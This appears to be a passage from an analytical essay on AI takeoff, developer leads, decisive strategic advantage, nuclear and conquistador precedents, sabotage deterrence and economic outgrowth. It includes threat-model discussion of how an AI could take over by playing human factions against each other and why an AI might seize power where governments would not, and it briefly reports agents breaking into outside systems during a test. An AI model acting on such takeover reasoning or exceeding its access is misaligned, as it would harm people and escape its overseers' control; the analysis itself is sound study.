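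Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes a more general argument against a fast takeoff in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that intelligence helps to choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. In his model, a very intelligent agent picks the most productive idea 90% of the time and otherwise guesses, while an ordinary agent picks it 10% of the time. If half of all ideas are productive, the intelligent agent succeeds 1.7 times as often per test, because guessing also works well. If one in a hundred is productive, it succeeds about eight times as often. However rare productive ideas are, the advantage cannot exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%.

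Luuk then simulated agents searching for improvements under different conditions. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time when tests were as slow as physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were as fast as software tests. In the software setting, adding steps where the agents had to wait for permission cut the intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. The waiting made less difference to the ordinary agent because it already spent most of its time on bad ideas.

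The model's conclusion is partly built into its assumption that every test takes a fixed time, however clever the agent is. A real researcher can often think of a quicker test or run many tests at once. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, and most AI research is digital. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to an AI that has to invent new materials or weapons than to one that improves its own software. Delays for permission are also partly a choice, and a developer that waits for approval at each step could lose its lead to one that doesn't.

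### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI agents are doing more research. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human researcher. In October they completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Their abilities were very uneven, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for running finished models. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

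In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

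The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss on OpenAI's own code for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

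A less dramatic explanation comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary human research would then have arrived all at once, helped by computing power that the company had not yet used. If so, the bend in the curve reflects the end of a delay, and the rate should settle down again. A few more models should show which explanation is better.

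Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Loss changed suddenly in 2026, but two indices of overall capability show no matching change. METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

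According to Chan and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The acceleration began well before AI was doing much research, so automated research cannot be the whole cause. They conclude that the productivity gains from automating research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

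### How far behind the followers are

Leads in AI are currently short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open models are Chinese, so the estimate also roughly indicates how far China trails the American leaders. Four months is a small advantage at today's pace, but if progress became ten times faster and the gap were still four months, the lead would be worth more than three years of today's progress.

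The comparison covers only released models. AI companies use their new systems internally first, so a developer with a much better unreleased system would have a larger lead than outsiders could see.

One reason the gap is so small may be distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

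Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), also says Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

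A leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself, which is much easier than stopping other kinds of copying. If distillation explains most of China's progress, the four-month gap could widen quickly once American companies stopped selling access to their newest systems. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research and on published ideas, withholding models would have much less effect.

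A leader may also slow down on purpose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had broken into outside systems during a test. A pause of that length would use up most of the 18-day lead from the earlier example, but only a small part of a four-month lead.

Companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together. Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which each company would promise not to cross until it could better understand and monitor its models. Followers could then catch up on that measure while the leader waited. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns afterwards. A leader could obey the limit and still pull ahead through reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find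 better training methods for when the limit was lifted.

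## When a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage

A developer could be far ahead in AI without having a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as technology and other strengths "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A developer with that capability has a decisive strategic advantage even if it never uses it.

World domination requires a very large advantage. France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the main cities of almost any enemy, but it does not dominate other countries. The EA Forum topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a dominant power may also have to be safe from attack, including by weapons that do not exist yet. The advantage required also changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be nearly enough today.

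Lesser advantages are easy to mistake for a decisive one. A first-mover advantage is what a company gains by entering a market early, such as loyal customers, but latecomers often overcome it, as Google did in search. A monopoly gives a company power over prices in one market but not over governments.

Ordinary military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage. In 1991 an American-led coalition overwhelmed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, quickly and with few losses. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), notes that some writers expect an army with AGI to beat one without it in the same way. Critics of the comparison say that Iraq's poor training, command and morale also mattered. The coalition could not have done the same to the Soviet Union, which could have answered with nuclear weapons.

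*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear" superweapons from a "strategic monopoly". A subnuclear superweapon, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, would let a state subdue others while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would also overturn nuclear deterrence, leaving rivals at the state's mercy. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

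### One winner or several

Bostrom argues that whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins. Several projects would go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate.

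To estimate a typical gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country followed the first after one month in human spaceflight, four months in satellites and in intercontinental missiles, three years in fusion bombs, four years in fission bombs and five years in missiles with several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so in a takeoff of moderate speed the leading project might or might not finish before the next one begins.

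Bostrom gives an example of a moderate takeoff that still produces one winner. The takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader needs nine months to reach crossover, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The rival is then three months short of crossover. He thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage at that point and could disable its competitors.

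The example assumes that a superintelligence can gain power over other people's laboratories and armies in the six months before the rival catches up. That may be true, but it does not follow from the speed of the takeoff.

Bostrom expected copying the leader to become harder as the gap grew, just as a cyclist who drops too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader's new methods might not work on the follower's older systems, and the leader could get better at stopping leaks or sabotaging competitors. An AI would also have no unhappy employees for a competitor to bribe.

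In a guest note to Grace's chapter summary, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. When a reader objected that the team would only have to beat the world's armies, he replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. For one of today's biggest projects, with a budget of $100 billion, the required increase would be about 100-fold.

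### Why an AI might use an advantage that a government would not

Bostrom lists several things that could stop people from using a decisive advantage and argues that they might not restrain an AI.

People usually value extra resources less the more they already have. Few would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a government would not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to them. It would accept either bet if the odds were slightly better, while most people would still refuse.

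People also follow moral rules, act out social roles and settle for results that are good enough. They know that revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised, which is a reason to hesitate before doing something unprecedented and irreversible. A superintelligence might be better at predicting the outcome.

People who seize power together also have to worry that their allies will turn on them. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent would not face this risk.

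Conquest is expensive, and even in the 1940s a nuclear war for world domination would have killed a huge number of people. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Many governments would find that much more tempting. If AI also replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, a human government would lose two of its main reasons for restraint.

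These arguments show that an AI need not share human restraint. They are weaker as predictions about any particular AI, because an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for obeying rules might pick up some of the same inhibitions. If copies of an AI came to want different things, they would also have the conspirators' problem.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 16, 1945, when it tested its first bomb, to August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. It did not turn this four-year lead into control of the world, possibly because it lacked the capability, the will, or the knowledge of how long the lead would last.

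The United States had fewer bombs than its military wanted for most of its nuclear monopoly. In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces wanted at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to Restricted Data, a blog about nuclear history. The country had enough material for one or two. According to the US Department of Energy, the year-end stockpile was 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. It therefore passed the 1945 minimum in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

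The usable arsenal was smaller than even these totals suggest. In early 1947 the parts in storage would probably have made about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* points out that American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases such as those in Britain. The B-36, which could fly much further, entered service in June 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951.

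American planners also doubted that bombing would be enough. They concluded that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring about surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and they expected it to make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

One objection is that the small stockpile was partly a choice. A government bent on conquest would have kept its factories on a wartime footing and built more bombers. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, estimates that a four-year lead would have been decisive and that a two-year lead probably would not. According to the post, atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war, including development costs, and had become about ten times cheaper by 1950, so the bomb's cost advantage was also arriving just as the monopoly ended.

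Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated using America's atomic monopoly to attack or threaten the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. It was also hard to win American support for international control, especially after news of Soviet atomic spying came out. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, the Truman administration meant to keep its monopoly for as long as possible.

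The American nuclear monopoly brought surprisingly little obedience. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, although it had no atomic bomb. Stalin evidently did not believe that the United States would destroy Soviet cities over Berlin.

A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggested that killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, so whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's values. This stretches Bostrom's definition, which is about ability. But it is a good point about practice, because a ruthless government could gain much more from the same arsenal than a reluctant one would.

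The United States also didn't know how soon other countries would get the bomb, and according to Asterisk, that question was a crucial influence on American policy. A government that expected to stay ahead for decades had little reason to do anything drastic.

Until about 1948, the United States probably failed to turn its nuclear monopoly into a decisive advantage mainly because it lacked the capability. Restraint has to explain more of what happened afterwards. By the end of 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer, so the American advantage may have been greatest after the monopoly ended. Still, the early years show why an invention shouldn't be equated with power. The Americans knew how to make the bomb in 1945, but they needed about as long to build a useful arsenal as the Soviet Union needed to catch up.

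### The Spanish conquests

Small advantages have sometimes been enough to defeat much larger powers. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans did this.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost many of his men in a retreat from the capital, and came back and conquered it in 1521. By then he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

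Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquests. Steel, horses and guns helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Inca emperor did not expect his guests to kidnap him.

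If this is right, an AI could take over by advising one human faction against another and ending up in charge of both, without miraculous weapons or even fighting people directly. A reader of Grace's summary objected that the Spanish won only because so many local people joined them, and Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too.

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's reading is about disease. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico and wrecked the Aztec army's command, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

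He had also written down predictions to test against the books. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he gave an 80% chance that disease had killed within a factor of ten as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies. This is a very loose test, since he would have been right even if disease had killed nine times as many enemies as allies. His better argument is Afonso, who succeeded without any plague, although he took ports and did not conquer the great Asian empires.

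Another problem is that the Spanish made up only about 1% of their own side in the final assault on the Aztec capital. The battle looks more like a large rebellion with Spanish leadership than a victory by 1,000 men, though the Spanish ended up ruling. In Peru the fighting went on until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival. Kokotajlo also chose cases where the invaders won. He answers that three such victories from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be luck, which seems reasonable, but the three cases are hardly independent.

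An even bigger difference from the present is that no Aztec or Inca army could reach Spain. Spain risked a few hundred men on Cortés's expedition, while a country that tried to conquer a nuclear power today could lose its own cities. The conquests are decent evidence that a small group can win a region by exploiting its divisions, but much weaker evidence that anyone could dominate a world with nuclear weapons.

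### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

The countries with the largest nuclear arsenals spread their weapons among submarines, mobile launchers, silos and aircraft, so that no single attack can destroy them all. To disarm such a country, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly every weapon before launch, stop the launch orders from getting through, or intercept the missiles in flight.

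The leader would have to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 200 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving ten. If the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is about a 65% chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that to 5%, the defences would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each missile. The leader would also have to trust these figures without having tried the whole plan. Several other countries have nuclear weapons too.

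Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help a state prevent a rival from retaliating. Better detection could locate mobile launchers or make the oceans "transparent" and reveal submarines. AI-generated deception could confuse the rival about what was happening, and better missile defences could stop its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues do not show that any of these methods would work, and they note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence in the Cold War without building an impermeable shield.

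A rival would respond in the meantime. It could build more missiles and decoys, hide its submarines better or prepare to launch sooner. Negele and colleagues write that AI could also help nuclear forces survive an attack, and that analysts disagree about whether its overall effect would be stabilising. If the rival's AI is only a few months behind, it may be good enough to devise many of these defences, especially where hiding weapons is cheaper than searching for them.

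Whether AI favours attackers probably depends on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours attackers in biology and in attacks on infrastructure, where old software can go unpatched for years. But they acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. AI can now break into well-protected test networks, but disabling a nuclear command system isolated from the internet would be much harder.

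Sudden changes in military power are rare. Negele and colleagues list the tank, stealth technology and early reconnaissance satellites among the few inventions that might count as "wonderweapons", and none of these let anyone rule the world. Even if an AI could design a better interceptor in an afternoon, somebody would still have to test it, build thousands and deploy them, probably in view of a rival's satellites. Robots could speed up this work, but somebody would have to build them first.

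A leader might not have to attack. Amadori and colleagues note that some supporters of the dominance doctrine want an alliance of democracies to use its lead to put diplomatic pressure on other countries, so that they agree not to build superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a propaganda campaign so effective that people elsewhere choose to lay down their arms. Diplomatic pressure works best if others believe the alliance could win a war, which brings back the problem of retaliation. Propaganda would avoid that problem, but it would have to succeed against governments with strong reasons to censor it.

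The case that a lead would give a decisive military advantage is weakest when the lead is short and the rivals have secure nuclear forces. It is much stronger if the leader stays ahead for years and can automate its factories as well as its research.

### Conflict before anyone has an advantage

Negele and colleagues argue that a state without AGI could see a rival's progress as a threat to its existence, because nobody could credibly promise to respect its interests afterwards. That fear could cause a crisis even if AGI turned out to give no decisive advantage.

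The frightened state might try to catch up whatever the risks, which could mean less testing and weaker safeguards. It might try to slow its rival with export controls or cyberattacks. In the most extreme case, its leaders might attack first because they believe that war is inevitable and that their chances will only get worse. Negele and colleagues stress that preventive wars have been rare, and that leaders may hold back out of caution or choose to negotiate.

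States have sometimes, but not always, attacked rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme but did not do so. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's enrichment equipment. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that an AI project in a weaker country would be in more danger of attack than one in the United States or China.

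### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to turn this danger into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published their proposal. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

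Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence has a strong reason to disable the project, because the rival will endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI and may dominate everyone else if it keeps control. A rival that knows this has less reason to start. They argue that this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

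The paper lists possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying and then hidden sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a model turns out worse than expected. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes on them, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The paper argues that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that a state could not easily protect itself by building underground. Doing so would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

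If the threats worked, the resulting standoff would delay superintelligence. The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states would use the time to agree on inspections, so that each could keep developing AI without frightening the others.

A state might not be able to see what it was supposed to prevent. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but not a discovery that makes existing chips ten times as useful. Hendrycks and colleagues rely largely on espionage, and write that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. They suggest that in the longer run, AI inspectors could check a rival's code and report only whether the rival was following the rules. But spying on a company that uses Slack is probably much easier than spying on a secret government project, which is what rivals would fear most.

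It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states leave everyday AI services alone and act against projects that could destabilise the balance of power, above all those that hand AI research over to AI entirely. But companies are automating their research gradually, so there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that waits for certainty may act too late. In Bostrom's example, only three months separate crossover from superintelligence.

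The third worry is escalation. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues argue that disabling a rival's project would be extremely difficult and that trying might speed up a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting this risk by making clear to everyone in advance how attacks would escalate, developing cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, and putting large data centres far from cities.

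Some of this advice conflicts. The recommended attacks leave few signs, and because training runs often go wrong anyway, the victim may not suspect sabotage. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that blames a failed training run on a software bug will start another. An open attack is a clearer warning, but it is much more likely to start a war.

The critics also point out that the superpowers took years, and had some very close calls, before they accepted that each could destroy the other. The Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the treaty limiting missile defences came ten years after that. In a takeoff lasting a year or two, governments would have to work out the equivalent rules in months.

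## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. If its economy outgrew all others by a wide enough margin, other countries would have little left to bargain or fight with. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examines this route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

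### Why a larger economy might pull away

Countries' economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and at equal growth rates that ratio would be the same in a hundred years.

Davidson thinks AGI could make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. Today, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots did all the work, the country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

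His formula for this kind of growth is Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/600. The larger one initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 6.7%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
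|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy stays exactly five years behind. It reaches 60 in year 5 and would reach 600 in year 14. As with a lead in AI research, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in size as growth speeds up.

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it must stop working before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI research and not whole economies, argues that a limit on how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next would stop the acceleration, leaving very fast exponential growth. If the same happened to economies, their shares of world output would stop changing once both were growing at the maximum rate.

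How far ahead the leader gets therefore depends on the maximum growth rate. In one of Davidson's examples, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If it stays 14 years ahead and output ends up doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times as large and more than 99% of the two countries' combined output. If output never doubles faster than every ten years, the same lead makes its economy only about 2.6 times as large.

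### Trade and supply chains

The calculation above assumes that the two economies don't interact. Real countries trade, and a group of countries that trade freely grows more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, they would be the larger economy, and with the constant used above, the American share would fall from 25% to about 6% in seven years. To outgrow the world, a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output.

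Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI would come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce just over 70% of the total. The same increase would take China to two thirds. This is a loose comparison, since Britain's rise took four centuries, started from a very small share with plenty of room to grow, and still left Britain far below half.

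A bloc of countries could produce half of world output without any growth. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. They would lose that majority if any one of them left, although the figure excludes some other allies, such as South Korea.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that cut off trade would have to rebuild these industries from scratch. Davidson replies that if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to get a deal that let it pull ahead. If output were doubling every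 year or faster, the country would soon recover what it lost.

This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and falls to a third of its former size, while the others, who have kept more of the supply chain, fall only to half. Each side then produces 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. The number of essential suppliers inside a country's borders could matter as much as the size of its economy.

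### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI has been easy to copy as well. Davidson notes that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it made similar systems much easier to build just by publishing a graph of how o1 improved with more computing power. Customers can also take apart any chip or robot a company sells them.

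He expects AI companies to spread the technology themselves, because doing so will make them the most money. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to make better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firm might keep most of the profit. Other German firms would learn from the new robots for free, and the American seller would have no reason to object.

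A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue, and their customers might turn to a rival country's AI. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States as it is now would make that effort, because it would shut out other democracies and make everyone poorer, including Americans, but a small group that had seized power there might. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

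Members of such an alliance might worry about the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. People who see this coming may prefer that nobody start. Davidson gives several reasons why this worry might not stop them. Some would take the risk, and others might use AI to make binding promises. He finds two other reasons more convincing. Members who share an ideology such as democracy may have no comparable cause to split later, and a single country's government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

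### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo thought diffusion would help followers less than Davidson expected, because people would still copy technology at human speed. If one country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere might need months to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they could make it. He also expected spying to get harder once AI did all the sensitive work.

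Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too. An AI that can design a product a hundred times faster should also be able to copy one a hundred times faster, since copying is the same kind of work with more clues. He also thought that spying and hacking accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads, compared with selling and publishing.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superintelligence and followers who would lack it for at least some months. Davidson then granted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. In that case, Germany might be unable to catch up even with the help of six-month-old Chinese AI.

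Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about industrial growth. Davidson expects software progress to reach a limit eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. They could then catch up if the robot economy still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then. He thought that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it, but he admitted that the United States would probably catch up quickly because it has far more computing power. The disagreement depends largely on how fast robots can build more robots, and there is very little evidence about that.

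Followers also do their own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that progresses separately through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, so blocking diffusion removes only one source of the follower's progress. China's own research is substantial. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

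### What governments are doing about diffusion

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries left the rest of the world behind, and describes a plan for American dominance that relies partly on exporting technology. Exports earn money and may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries technology that could help them keep up.

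Chinese companies had been able to get around US restrictions on buying advanced chips by renting them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to close this gap. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

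Access to the models has become less equal. Anton Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic's limited release of a Mythos model in April 2026 at first included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand access, the American government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a handful of American companies had a two-month head start in using the most capable model.

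These measures look more like an attempt to hold back one rival than to outgrow the world, which fits Davidson's view of the most likely case. They still fall far short of the effort he thinks success would require. American companies continue to sell AI to most of the world, and in the German example, ordinary sales to friendly countries move the factories abroad.

### Energy from space

A country could also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever could collect the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the planet combined. Davidson suggests that a country might use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength to take nearly all of that energy.

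Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world economy could get much more than 60% of the solar system. Other countries would have strong reasons to object, because they could see that they would be powerless afterwards. The leader might win them over by promising to respect their sovereignty, if they believed the promise, or it might reach space so far ahead of them that nobody could compete.

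Space could matter even if every country claimed resources only in proportion to its economic output. If a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead, its share will fall again once it reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. But if it uses a lead of a few years to claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and can defend that claim, it will keep that energy permanently, even after everyone's technology is equal.

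### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then have nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, adjusted for quality, but hardly any of its factories, machines and buildings.

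Those are worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. It would have to build its own before it lost its monopoly, using machines that make more machines. Davidson imagines that it starts with $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months. If the equipment doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined. But he estimated that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

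He later decided that the clock should start when rapid software progress ends, because the company would by then have much better AI and more experience with robots. That makes the scenario more plausible. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, he thought the most likely version involved a six-month lead and about $250 billion of equipment. The company would then have to double its equipment about every 17 days on average to overtake the rest of the world, and he still thinks it probably wouldn't succeed.

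Other businesses could slow an AI company's growth. A company such as ASML has knowledge that an AI company would badly want, some of it in employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection. ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could avoid this by hiring ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or taking over ASML itself. The AI company could pay for this by selling medicines, films and software.

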